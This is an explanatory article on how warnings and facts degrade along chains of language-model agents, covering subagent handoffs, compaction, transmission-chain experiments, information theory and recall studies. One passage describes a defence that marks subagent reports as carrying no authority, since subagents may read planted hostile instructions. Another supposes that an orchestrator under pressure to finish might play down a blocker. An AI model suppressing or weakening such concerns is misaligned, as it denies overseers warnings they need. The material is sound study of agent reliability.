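# How information degrades as it passes through chains of language model agents

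## Chains of agents and what it means for a message to degrade

A language model agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works on a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a command line. Developers often connect several agents, partly because one model can read only a limited amount of text at once and partly because agents can work on separate parts of a job at the same time. The agents communicate mostly through written messages. An agent that receives a message usually can't see the files, test results and reasoning behind it, so it often can't tell whether the writer left something out.

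Information degrades along a chain of agents when a later reader can no longer learn something that an earlier agent knew and that the reader needed. Shortening a message doesn't by itself degrade it. A subagent that reduces ten thousand lines of test output to the two tests that failed may have left out nothing its reader needed. The most worrying case is the loss of a concern, meaning a warning, objection or unresolved problem that one agent raises and that should reach the person in charge. The main question is how the chance of a concern reaching that person changes as the chain gets longer. Experiments disagree about how much is lost along the way.

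### How agents hand work to one another

In the simplest arrangement, an orchestrator divides a job among subagents, reads their reports and answers the human. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The orchestrator writes a delegation message that summarises the task. The subagent starts from that message with a fresh context window (the span of text a model can read at one time), so it does not see the earlier conversation or the files the orchestrator has opened. It does its work, which may involve reading many logs, and sends back a summary. Anthropic's documentation for its software development kit states the rule more strictly: "only its final message returns to the parent". LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, describes its subagents in much the same way, and OpenAI recommends that subagents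 return summaries instead of raw intermediate output.

Each delegation involves two handoffs, one to the subagent and one back to the orchestrator. A handoff is the text that one agent passes to the next, which reads it in place of the original material. Information can be lost in either handoff. A rule that the user mentioned early in the conversation will generally reach the subagent only if the orchestrator repeats it or the project's instruction file contains it. Most Claude Code subagents load that file, but Explore, the built-in agent for searching code, does not, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach the subagent. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far. This avoids the loss in the first handoff, but a fork still sends back only its final result.

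Developers keep the reports short on purpose. Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026) that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. He describes a session in which the orchestrator checked on its running subagents and the tool pulled in a full raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments used to measure text length for models). The transcript then stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn, competing for its attention. Garg acknowledges that his evidence is one incident without exact token accounting, and he calls his conclusion a belief. If he is right, a system that passed everything along to avoid losing information would give up much of the reason for having subagents.

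The full record usually survives. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript for 30 days by default, and the orchestrator can resume most subagents and question them. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide likewise describes how developers can inspect each subagent's history afterwards. A finding missing from a message therefore often still exists in a file, but no agent in the chain will open that file unless a message gives it a reason to. Re-grounding means giving a later agent the original material along with the previous agent's message, so that the agent doesn't need a reason to look for it.

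Agents can also work in sequence. A planner drafts a plan, a reviewer checks it, and an executor carries it out. In Anthropic's example, one subagent finds performance problems in some code and a second one fixes them. In Claude Code, the reviewer reports to the orchestrator, which passes what it considers relevant to the agent that makes the changes. The orchestrator here acts as a relay, an agent that passes a message on. The executor receives a reviewer's objection only in the orchestrator's wording.

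The last kind of handoff involves a single agent. When an agent's working history nears the limit of what the model can read, the software replaces the history with a summary and the agent continues from there. Developers call this compaction. It counts as a handoff because the agent then relies on the summary, much as a new agent taking over the work would. Claude Code compacts automatically for both orchestrators and subagents. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) extended compaction in its editor extension and desktop app to conversations of more than 200,000 tokens that the user has left idle. The software summarises the conversation, and the model may work from that summary when the user returns.

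### How many layers systems allow

Subagents can sometimes start subagents of their own, so a finding may pass through several agents before it reaches the human. A hop is one step in which an agent reads the previous message and writes the next. A finding from a subagent directly below the orchestrator reaches the human after one hop, because the orchestrator reads the subagent's report and writes its own. A finding from three layers below the orchestrator takes three hops.

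The limits on depth have changed several times. Anthropic (2026) introduced nested subagents in Claude Code in June 2026 with a cap of five levels. In July a new version turned nesting off by default, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), a post on a Japanese software company's blog. By November Anthropic's guide gave a default of three layers below the main conversation, which users could change. For Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, OpenAI's *Subagents* guide gave a default of one layer in May 2026 and advised against raising it, though the settings OpenAI published by September no longer included a depth limit. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for developers who build on GPT-5.6 sets no fixed depth limit. Where Anthropic and OpenAI explain their limits, they cite cost and runaway spawning, not the accuracy of what subagents report back.

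OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, allows five layers by default. Its *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that results travel up one level at a time. Each parent sees only what its direct children report, and combines those reports before reporting upward. A problem found at the fifth layer is thus rewritten five times before it reaches the user, and four of the five agents that rewrite it have no direct contact with the agent that found it.

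These figures describe what the systems permit, not how people ordinarily use them. Many jobs probably never go below one layer. But depth undercounts the hops in a long job, because each agent on the path may also compact its own history.

### An example: the backups that nobody has restored

Suppose a company wants to migrate its customer database, which means changing how the database stores its records. A migration that goes wrong can damage data, so the company relies on backups. The orchestrator sends a subagent to check that everything is ready. The subagent finds that the backup job runs every night but that nobody has ever restored one of the backups in a test. Nobody knows, in other words, whether the backups work. It reports:

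> Do not run the migration. No one has tested restoring these backups. The database owner can approve the migration after a successful test restore. Until then, work can continue on a copy of the database.

This kind of concern is a blocker, which forbids an action until someone meets a stated condition. It has four parts, each in its own sentence.

The first part of the message is the stop, which forbids the migration. Without it, the rest is only an observation about backups. The second is the unmet condition, the missing test restore, which explains why the stop exists and what would end it. The third is the name of the person who can lift the stop. If that goes missing, the orchestrator may reasonably assume that it can clear the migration itself. The fourth is the safe alternative, which is easy to undervalue. An orchestrator told to make progress can respect a stop much more easily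 when the same message gives it something useful to do in the meantime.

The condition matters more in Claude Code because it puts a header on each subagent's report stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside carry no authority from the user. This is a sensible defence, since a subagent may have read web pages or files with hostile instructions planted in them. But it also means that the orchestrator receives "do not run the migration" as a claim to evaluate, which it can do properly only if the report includes the reason.

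### Ways a concern can fail

The subagent may list the backups, as asked, without mentioning that there was no restore test, because that didn't seem to belong in the answer. Or it may include the warning and a later agent may drop it, so that the human reads "backups run nightly, ready to migrate".

Weakening is harder to spot. "The team may want to test a restore before migrating" keeps the subject and most of the vocabulary, but a reader would take it as advice, not a prohibition. A distorted message may keep its force but get the content wrong. For example, an agent might write in its summary that the last restore test failed, when no test ever took place, or that the orchestrator can approve the migration once tonight's backup finishes. Sometimes all four parts arrive intact and the reader runs the migration anyway.

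The remedy depends on which of these has happened. More careful relaying can't help with a concern that no agent wrote down, or with one that the orchestrator read and overrode. Dropping, weakening and distortion happen in transit, and they are what people usually mean by a message degrading. An experiment that records only whether the migration ran can't tell any of these failures apart. Some disappearances aren't failures. If the database owner completes a test restore halfway through the job, the orchestrator should stop passing the blocker on. To measure loss, an experimenter needs a setting where blockers can't be resolved partway through.

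### Transmission chains

In a transmission chain experiment, each participant sees only the previous participant's version of some material and passes on their own, as in the children's game of telephone. No new facts enter along the way, so the experimenter can compare any two versions to see what changed. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932, and researchers have used it since to study how stories and customs change as people pass them on.

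Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, adapted it to language models. Each model received an instruction and a text, and its output became the next model's text, with the instruction unchanged:

$$text_{i+1} = LLM(task, text_i)$$

Perez and colleagues started chains from 20 human-written texts and ran each for 50 steps, repeating each chain five times. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. To test whether texts drift toward the same end state (an "attractor" in the study of cultural evolution) wherever they begin, they fitted a straight line predicting a text's final score on some property from its starting score. A flat line means that the final score no longer depends on the starting score. Looser instructions produced stronger attraction. Texts after many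 steps often differed measurably from texts after one step, so a test of a single handoff can miss changes that appear only over a long chain.

The method carries over to agents with two reservations. First, Bartlett's participants reproduced stories from memory, whereas a model has the previous message in its input as it writes. When a warning disappears, the model has omitted it rather than forgotten it in any ordinary sense. Second, agents at work are seldom asked to rephrase a text. What an orchestrator working on a migration passes on depends partly on that task. The wording of the instruction already changed the results in Perez and colleagues' plain setting, so a real task would probably affect them too.

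### How experimenters score fidelity

Perez and colleagues scored toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Those scores suit a study of drift, but they don't measure fidelity, which is how well a later message preserves the content of the original. For example, a version of the subagent's report that left out the stop might have almost the same length and reading difficulty as the original. Experiments on fidelity generally use one of the following approaches.

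Recall is the most direct measure. The experimenter lists known facts from the original and counts the share that can still be recovered from a later message. If nineteen of twenty facts survive, recall is 95 per cent. Comparing neighbouring messages gives per-hop survival, the probability that an item present in one message is still present in the next. Recall depends heavily on the list, though. If the stop is one entry among twenty, losing it lowers recall by five points, as much as losing the name of the backup software. Anyone studying warnings therefore has to score the parts of the warning separately, and also decide how to look for them, since a search for exact words will miss a faithful paraphrase.

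Similarity scores don't require the list. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long series of numbers, so that texts with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Because each vector represents a whole text, the score can stay close to 1 even when a report loses a sentence as important as "Do not run the migration." As a rough illustration, suppose that a text's vector is the average of its sentences' vectors, that the report has twenty sentences, and that all the sentence vectors have the same length. Deleting one sentence leaves a similarity of $\sqrt{19/20}$, or about 0.975, even if the sentences are unrelated, with a cosine of 0 between any two. If they share a subject and the cosine between any two is 0.5, the similarity is about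 0.999.

Real embedding models do more than average sentences, so those numbers show only the direction of the problem. A small change in wording can do just as much damage. For example, "the migration must not run" and "the migration can now run" are about the same thing and use nearly the same words, but they have opposite meanings. A high similarity score is decent evidence that a message is still about the right subject, but weak evidence that it still includes the blocker.

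The remaining approach is to have another language model judge how well the second text preserves the first. A judge can recognise a paraphrase, and the experimenter can ask it about the content that matters, such as whether the message still forbids the migration and until when. If asked only to rate faithfulness from one to ten, the judge may well give a high score to a fluent summary that has lost one sentence. It can also miss the same errors as the models it is grading, particularly if it is the same model. A careful study checks a sample of the judge's verdicts against those of human readers.

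## The case that every relay adds loss

A mathematical limit and several experiments support the expectation that long chains lose information. In the experiments, texts drifted or answers got worse as more models handled them. The limit applies however capable the agents are, provided that each one works only from the message before it. It doesn't specify how much information is lost, and in the experiments the amount depended heavily on the agents' instructions.

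### Why a later agent cannot recover what a message left out

In the migration example, suppose the subagent reports that nobody has tested restoring a backup, and the orchestrator tells the next agent only that backups run every night. Even if the next agent is much more capable than the orchestrator, it can't tell from this message whether anyone has tested a restore, because the orchestrator could have written the same sentence if someone had.

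The data-processing inequality is the general form of this observation. Information theory measures how much a message $M$ reveals about a fact $X$ by their mutual information, $I(X;M)$, the number of bits by which reading $M$ reduces a reader's uncertainty about $X$. If a restore test is equally likely to have happened or not, $I(X;M)$ is one bit when the message states which, and zero when the message is worded the same either way.

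Call the subagent's report $M_1$ and the orchestrator's message $M_2$. The derivation needs one assumption, that the orchestrator saw nothing bearing on $X$ except $M_1$. Someone who already has $M_1$ then learns nothing more about $X$ from $M_2$. In symbols, $I(X;M_2\mid M_1)=0$, where the bar means "given". The two messages together hold the same information about $X$ whichever one a reader opens first, so

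$$I(X;M_1) + I(X;M_2\mid M_1) = I(X;M_2) + I(X;M_1\mid M_2)$$

The second term on the left is zero, which leaves

$$I(X;M_2) = I(X;M_1) - I(X;M_1\mid M_2)$$

The subtracted term is whatever $M_1$ would still reveal to someone who had already read $M_2$. That is the loss at this hop, and it can't be negative, so $M_2$ never holds more about $X$ than $M_1$ does. The same reasoning applies to each later hop, and the losses add up:

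$$I(X;M_n) = I(X;M_1) - \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} I(X;M_k\mid M_{k+1})$$

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to language model agents and give a version for decisions. Someone holding $M_1$ could always produce $M_2$ by the relay's procedure and then answer as a reader of $M_2$ would, so the lowest error rate achievable from $M_1$ is never higher than the lowest achievable from $M_2$. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves the same for any arrangement of agents without loops and for any way of scoring errors. An agent that reads all the original messages and makes the best use of them can't do worse than one that reads a digest.

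A relay can lose information without any agent making a mistake. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes accurate reports from reports that are sufficient for the decision. Suppose one subagent learns that the backups are in a new file format, and another learns that the restore program reads only the old format. Each honestly reports, based on what it has seen, that a restore is 90 per cent likely to work. Together, the two facts show that the restore will fail, but nobody can work that out from the two percentages.

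### Texts that drift toward the same place

The line that Perez and colleagues fitted to their telephone-game chains gives a text's score after 50 steps, $p_{50}$, from the score of the original, $p_0$:

$$p_{50} = a + s\,p_0$$

If the same line also described the next 50 steps, and the 50 after that, the score would settle at $a/(1-s)$ whenever $s$ lies between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call that value the attractor's position and take $1-s$ as its strength. For example, suppose the score is text length, with invented values of 300 characters for $a$ and 0.4 for $s$. A text of 1,000 characters would be 700 characters long after one 50-step chain, 580 after a second and 532 after a third. A text of 200 characters would grow to 380, then 452, then 481. Both are approaching 500, and the strength is 0.6. If the slope were 0, a reader with only the last text could not tell whether the source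 was long or short. To check the method, Perez and colleagues estimated attractors from the first 10 steps, and the predictions matched the texts at step 50 well by eye.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense, but even a slope of 0.95 counts as an attractor, of strength 0.05, so the strengths are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and toxic texts became harmless within a few steps, almost regardless of how toxic they were at first. Rephrasing, the instruction closest to what a relay does, left the spread of positive and negative texts roughly unchanged. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them.

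The ranking of the models could also change as the chain grew longer. After one step, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, probably the most capable of them, had significantly weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, which suggests that drift shrinks as models improve. In later experiments, a capable model could relay a message with almost no loss. Perez and colleagues also did not count facts.

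### A hundred rounds of translation

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts survive repeated translation. A model translated an English document into another language and back, and repeated this for 100 rounds. The documents were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news). The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and some chains also included Gemma 2 9B. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each English version into single claims and checked each one against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports.

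One Llama chain through Thai started with a text about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The text was still recognisable after two rounds. By the tenth, the fine was in dollars and had been given to a bus. By the fiftieth, the fine had become compensation and an explosion had been added. In the final version, a small car received the compensation.

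Languages close to English did far less damage. Mohamed and colleagues report an average gradient, the average rate at which the score fell. On the news articles, with French as the intermediate language, it was −0.004 for Llama and −0.007 for Mistral. With Thai, it was −0.018 for Llama and −0.038 for Mistral. These can't be losses per round over all 100 rounds, since a score that starts at 1 can't fall by 0.038 a hundred times. The gradients are useful for comparing languages and models, but they don't give a per-hop survival rate.

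More complicated chains used more languages in each round and picked a model at random for each translation.

| Languages besides English | Models in the pool | Translations per round | Score after 10 rounds | Score after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Thai | 2 | 3 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai | 3 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai, Chinese, German | 2 | 5 | 0.054 | 0.04 |

After ten of the hundred rounds, the original supported only 5 to 8 per cent of the claims, so nearly all the loss came early. The chain with four intermediate languages degraded fastest, but it also had five translations in each round instead of three, so the extra loss may come from the number of translations rather than the number of languages.

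The effect of mixing models is less clear than Mohamed and colleagues suggest when they conclude that complexity often amplifies distortion. Adding Gemma to the pool slowed the loss, which they attribute to Gemma's larger size. In two-model chains that translated through French, the mixture did slightly worse than either model alone, while through Thai its result fell between theirs. When the models rephrased English text instead of translating it, the mixture of all three drifted fastest. Whether an extra model helps probably depends on how good it is at the task.

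They tested two ways to reduce the loss, each on 30 news articles with Llama. The first, tested with French, was to lower the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At a temperature of 1 the score kept falling, while at almost zero it dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed put. A model with almost no randomness gives nearly the same output whenever it gets the same input, so once a round trip reproduces its own starting text, every later round trip will too. The second was to change the prompt. Explicitly banning the model from adding, omitting or changing details preserved more than simply asking it to translate.

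Mohamed and colleagues conclude that distortion is unavoidable, but this is hard to reconcile with a score that stopped falling. They also tested only small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and say larger ones need testing. The scoring method is a more important limit for warnings, because it counts only whether the later text's claims are true to the original. A version that drops "do not run the migration" and gets everything else right would score 1. Omission could therefore be much worse or much better than the distortion the experiment measured.

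### From 90.7 to 22.5 per cent in five stages

The sharpest fall comes from an experiment in which the agents had a task to complete. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) gave agents 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. A single GPT-4.1 mini agent answered 90.7 per cent correctly.

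In the three-stage version, an analyst read the question and its options and wrote two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant. Its instructions included "Do NOT answer the question." A second agent read only that analysis and reasoned through the choices, and a third read only that reasoning and picked a letter. Ao and colleagues describe the two-stage and five-stage versions only as the same idea with fewer or more stages. Accuracy was 41.2 per cent with two stages, 43.5 with three and 22.5 with five, compared with 25 for random guessing.

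These figures often show large losses, but they are weaker evidence that the decay is steady. Of the 68.2 points lost over five stages, 49.5 were lost at the first handoff. Adding a third stage caused no further loss, and adding two more caused a loss of 21 points. If every relay lost a similar share of what it received, the decline would be much smoother.

GPT-4.1 mini evidently knew most of the answers, since it got nine in ten right when it saw the questions, but the later agents didn't have the questions. A letter such as C means something only to an agent that knows which option was C, and the analyst's prompt didn't ask it to repeat the options. If its analysis left them out, the rest of the chain had to guess. So this experiment is better evidence of what happens when a handoff's instructions don't ask for what the next agent needs than of gradual loss over repeated relaying. This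 failure is realistic, since an orchestrator that asks for "a brief analysis of the backup system" may get a good analysis that lacks the one sentence it needed.

Ao and colleagues also compared message formats on 50 of the questions. When the agents passed on only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, a three-stage chain reached 75.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.1 per cent for prose. They report a loss of about 2.8 points per stage with the numbers and 8.5 with prose, and attribute the difference to the more structured format. But the messages also differed in content. An agent that writes down a probability for each option has in effect answered the question, which the prose analyst was told not to do.

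Ao and colleagues also asked each agent which letter it would choose at that point, and measured how far the beliefs moved from those of the single agent. Accuracy fell more on questions where the final beliefs had moved further, with a correlation of 0.72 over three stages and 0.44 over five. Both quantities come from the same final answers, so some correlation is bound to appear, and the researchers advise reading the result qualitatively.

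Work on other pipelines supports the idea that the instructions cause much of the loss. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compares pipelines while keeping the model, the stages, the prompts and the length allowance fixed, and reports losses of up to 40.5 accuracy points at the interfaces between stages. Changing one stage's instruction raised the loss from 4.5 points to 36.5. When a stage listed only the quantities in an arithmetic problem, it left out the relationships between them, which the next stage needed. The paper recommends instructing the stage to keep those relationships too. Of the 118 statistical tests in the main group, only 70 still showed an effect after correcting for the number of tests.

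*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) studies pipelines in which each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output. On 120 arithmetic problems without faults, the pipeline did worse than a single direct call with three of four models. With the fourth, the difference was too small to tell which did better. A single fault introduced at the first stage left the pipelines with only 37, 29, 23 and 67 per cent of their fault-free accuracy, depending on the model. That they kept any accuracy is compatible with the inequality, because redundancy in a message can let the next agent correct an error. For example, if a relay garbles a total but passes on the figures that make it up, the next agent can add them again.

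### When the later agent can look something up

The derivation assumed that an agent learns about the source only from the previous message. In practice, agents often have tools, and the original files usually still exist. If the agent that runs the migration also opens the backup logs and finds no sign of a restore, its report can contain information missing from the orchestrator's message. In that case $I(X;M_2\mid M_1)$ is not zero and the inequality no longer follows.

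Ao and colleagues tested the value of an outside source with a single agent. They asked it questions about 200 invented entities, which no model could have read about. The agent scored 24.3 per cent without a lookup tool, about the rate of guessing, and 82.7 with one. Access to Wikipedia didn't help on the MMLU questions, presumably because the model already knew the relevant facts. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent with Wikipedia and 90.7 without it. These experiments tested access to evidence, not whether a later agent in a relay would look for it.

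*The Decomposition Tax* attributes the loss on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems, to the later stage not having the original problem. Giving that stage filler text recovered none of the loss, even though the filler added at least 60 per cent as many tokens as the problem would have. The benefit of re-grounding, or giving the stage the original problem again, therefore came from what the added text contained. *The Decomposition Tax* also concludes that re-grounding should happen at the stage right after the lossy handoff.

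When a later agent can go back to the source, a message can also shorten its search. Ao and colleagues' revised paper, from November 2026, centres on this case. In one of its constructions, with numbers filled in, an inspector sees which of ten machines are working and which of 1,024 places holds a spare. Its message has room for the machines' status or the spare's location, but not both. About 95 per cent of requests ask about one of the machines, and the rest ask for the spare. If the coordinator must answer at once, the inspector should report the machines' status, because the coordinator will then be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. But if the coordinator can check the source, a request for the spare may then take 1,023 checks. Reporting the spare's location makes the coordinator wrong about 48 per cent of the time when it must answer at once, but lets it settle any request with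 at most one check.

In practice, a short report should include what the reader would find hardest to rediscover. An agent can quickly look up the size of last night's backup, but a restore test that nobody ran leaves no entry in any log, so an agent would have to think to check for one. The missing test should therefore be one of the last things a relay cuts.

### Holding information and using it

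The inequality compares what two readers could work out if each made perfect use of its information, but language models use information imperfectly. Tran and Kiela account for this by letting the single agent's use of a long or noisy context degrade. The inequality then no longer guarantees that the single agent beats a group of agents that pass well-made summaries, because a model may extract more from such a summary than from the full record, even if the summary contains less information.

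Tran and Kiela found a small advantage for a single agent over several multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same allowance of thinking tokens (the text a model writes to itself while reasoning). With 500 thinking tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0 per cent and a sequence of agents passing messages forward averaged 37.6. With only 100, the sequence was ahead, 36.4 to 29.0, though Tran and Kiela say that neither side produced useful reasoning on so little. At every larger allowance, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it. The gap of 1.4 points at 500 tokens is far smaller than Ao and colleagues' 49.5, so splitting up a job doesn't necessarily destroy the information in it.

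*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* notes a similar limit to its proof. An agent that reads everything is the ideal, but its context window caps how many messages it can take in, which is why developers build layers. The proof supports keeping the layers few and the reports good, but it can't show that a job too large for one agent would go better without layers.

A message may also contain a warning that its reader doesn't use. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) splits the total loss into three parts that add up to it: what the sender knew but didn't write, what the message contained but the reader didn't take up, and what the reader took up but didn't turn into the right action. Replaying one fixed message to the reader isolates the reader's share, since the sender's loss stays fixed. Ao and colleagues' final accuracy combines all three parts, so a wrong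 final answer doesn't by itself show that the message had lost the correct one.

Finally, the inequality permits a loss of zero, since it requires only that $M_2$ hold no more information about the source than $M_1$. A relay that copies the blocker word for word loses nothing, and neither would a hundred such relays in a row. A paraphrase does just as well if it keeps all four parts. Some steps in these experiments also showed little or no measurable loss. Ao and colleagues' relay was no less accurate with three agents than with two, and at the lowest temperature Mohamed and colleagues' French chains lost almost nothing after the second round.

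## The case that a capable model relays nearly everything

The data-processing inequality allows a relay to lose nothing, but it doesn't establish whether language models can achieve this. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) sent short work briefs through six hops and counted how many of their facts reached the end. A strong model preserved nearly all of them in every message format, while a much smaller model lost between 18 and 39 per cent. All the agents were instructed to pass on the complete message, and that instruction matters a good deal.

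### Twelve facts, five formats and six hops

Each brief is a handoff for a job in software migration, incident response or logistics. A program generated each brief from a template and twelve invented facts, so Zeng knew what it contained and no model could already know the answers. A software brief names the ticket's owner, a reviewer and an on-call contact, and gives figures such as a deadline, a budget and two port numbers. It also states which migration step must come first, when the team may deploy, and that nobody may roll back the database schema (the structure of its records).

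The first agent read the brief and rewrote the whole handoff in an assigned format. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's message and rewrote that in the same format. There were five:

- free prose, with no further constraints
- precise prose, with an added instruction to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly
- JSON, a notation for labelled fields, with six fixed fields: title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions
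- triples, where each line gives a subject, a relation and an object
- key-value lines, where each fact gets its own label and no fixed list of labels exists

Zeng calls the strong relay "a strong API model" in the main text but identifies it in an appendix as DeepSeek-v4-flash. The weak relay was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 1.5 billion parameters, in a compressed version that ran on a single consumer graphics card. The strong relay handled 100 briefs in each format, and the weak one handled 50.

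To measure recall, Zeng had the strong model read each message without the original brief and answer twelve questions, one per fact. A program then compared the answers with the true values. The strong model read the messages from both relays, so a weaker reader can't explain the weak relay's lower scores. A second check used no model and searched each message for the exact wording of each fact.

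### Almost no loss with the strong relay

After six hops, the strong relay's recall was at least 0.973 in every format. Key-value lines had the lowest recall, which at 12 facts per brief means about one missing fact for every three briefs ($12 \times 0.027 \approx 0.32$). Precise prose scored 1.000, so all 1,200 facts in its 100 briefs arrived.

Most of the small loss happened when the first agent converted the brief into its format. Key-value lines lost 2.7 points at the first hop and then stayed level for the other five. Free prose was the only format that kept drifting, and it lost just 0.4 points between the first hop and the sixth. If this pattern holds more widely, a capable model is most likely to lose a concern when it first writes it up, and another relay adds little risk.

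Precise prose also used fewer tokens than JSON, 143 per message compared with 194. The difference in total cost was larger, about 63 per cent, because the strong model did roughly four times as much hidden reasoning when it had to write JSON. A developer with a capable model therefore gains little from requiring a rigid format instead of asking for precision in a sentence.

Zeng began to repeat the experiment with another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-pro, but the budget ran out after 2,841 of 3,000 messages. On the exact-wording check, precise prose went from 0.999 after one hop to 0.995 after six, and JSON went from 0.999 to 1.000. Free prose again declined slowly, from 0.964 to 0.951. The near-lossless result therefore probably isn't specific to DeepSeek's model, although these scores cover only the 66 to 76 complete chains per format.

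### Why JSON rose from fourth place to second

With the weak relay, recall after six hops ranged from 0.612 for triples to 0.817 for precise prose, a gap of 20.5 points. The gap for the strong relay on the same briefs was 2.3 points. Zeng also reports that the standard deviation across formats was 8.7 times as large for the weak relay as for the strong one, or 2.2 times as large on the exact-wording check. The gaps in points are easier to trust than these ratios, because the strong relay's standard deviation is so close to zero that small changes in it change the ratios a lot.

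Format has two opposing effects. First, converting a prose brief into a rigid structure is hard for a small model, which drops facts in the process. After one hop, recall was 0.962 for precise prose, 0.800 for JSON and 0.765 for key-value lines.

The second is drift, the further loss as later agents rewrite the message. Over the next five hops, JSON lost 4.7 points, key-value lines 14.2, precise prose 14.5, triples 20.7 and free prose 21.8. JSON started fourth but finished second because free prose and triples, which had been ahead of it, lost much more. When Zeng resampled the briefs at random many times, JSON finished second in 98 per cent of the samples.

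The exact-wording check gives a similar picture for the weak relay:

| Format | Recall after 1 hop | Recall after 6 hops | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 0.947 | 0.815 | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 0.873 | 0.707 | 16.6 |
| JSON | 0.842 | 0.800 | 4.2 |
| Triples | 0.830 | 0.645 | 18.5 |
| Key-value lines | 0.725 | 0.593 | 13.2 |

After the first hop, JSON ranks third on this check and fourth on the other. The difference in rank means little, because JSON and triples were within two points of each other on both measures. After that, JSON loses information slowly on both.

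Zeng suggests that JSON drifted less because its fixed fields give every fact a stable place. Each agent finds the prohibitions under "prohibitions" and puts them back there, whereas an agent writing key-value lines may choose new labels each time. Key-value lines lost about as much as JSON at the first hop and then three times as much afterwards, which is evidence that JSON's advantage didn't arise only because the first hop had already removed its most fragile facts. But Zeng tested only one format with fixed fields, and acknowledges that the advantage could also come from JSON's nested layout or from how common JSON is in training data.

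After six hops, precise prose was still ahead of JSON by about six points. If each kept losing facts at its current rate, JSON would overtake prose around the ninth or tenth hop, but nobody ran these chains that far. Zeng also proposes having a strong model write the first message in JSON and weak models relay it. That would avoid the facts lost when weak models encode the message and keep JSON's slower loss over later hops, but Zeng hasn't tested it.

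### A second task barely changed the result

Agents in real systems usually do more than relay messages. To imitate this, Zeng had the strong model write which part of the handoff was the most time-critical and why, then rewrite the handoff. A program removed the analysis before the next agent saw the message. The agents wrote 24 to 53 per cent more text, depending on the format, but recall after six hops changed by no more than 0.4 points in any format. Allowing for chance, Zeng puts the largest plausible effect at 1.8 points.

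This is good evidence that a little extra thinking doesn't distract a capable relay, but weaker evidence about an orchestrator in the middle of a job. In Zeng's design, the analysis didn't compete with the handoff for space, and no agent had a goal that a fact in the handoff could obstruct. An orchestrator trying to finish a migration has a reason to play down a sentence that forbids it. Zeng also ran the extra task only with the strong relay, whose recall had little room to fall.

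### A planted error survived too

A relay that preserves everything will also preserve mistakes. Zeng tested this with the weak relay on 40 briefs in each format. After the third hop, a program replaced the owner's name with one that appeared nowhere in the brief. In one case, Felix Okafor became Hassan Petrov. The chain then split into two branches that ran for three more hops, one with the wrong name and one with the right name. Because the branches shared their first three hops, any later difference between them must come from the planted name or from chance.

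The swap was possible in 164 of the 200 chains. In the other 36, the relay had already lost the owner's name. In those 164, the wrong name was still in the message after the sixth hop in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. The right name remained about as often in the other branch, in 86 to 100 per cent of chains. A relay reading "Hassan Petrov" has no reason to doubt it, because nothing else in the brief depends on who the owner is. Zeng notes that no format could have corrected an error like this.

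In the migration example, the name of the person who can lift the stop is a fact of this kind. If the subagent names the wrong person, careful relaying will deliver the wrong name to the orchestrator, which may then accept approval from someone without the authority to give it. An agent could catch this only by looking up the owner somewhere else.

Zeng found no sign that the wrong name damaged the other eleven facts. The data rule out a loss of more than about 3 points for triples, but for free prose the loss could be as high as 13. Zeng didn't run the error test with the strong relay, which would presumably keep a wrong name at least as well, given how well it kept everything else.

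### What the instruction decides

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, also used the telephone game, but with a longer chain and looser material. They passed ten very short stories along chains of 15 agents, with prompts worded so that the agents would paraphrase rather than copy. A program scored each version's similarity to the original, and the researchers counted a score below 0.74 as a distortion. By that standard, 75.8 per cent of GPT-3.5's versions were distorted and none of GPT-4's were.

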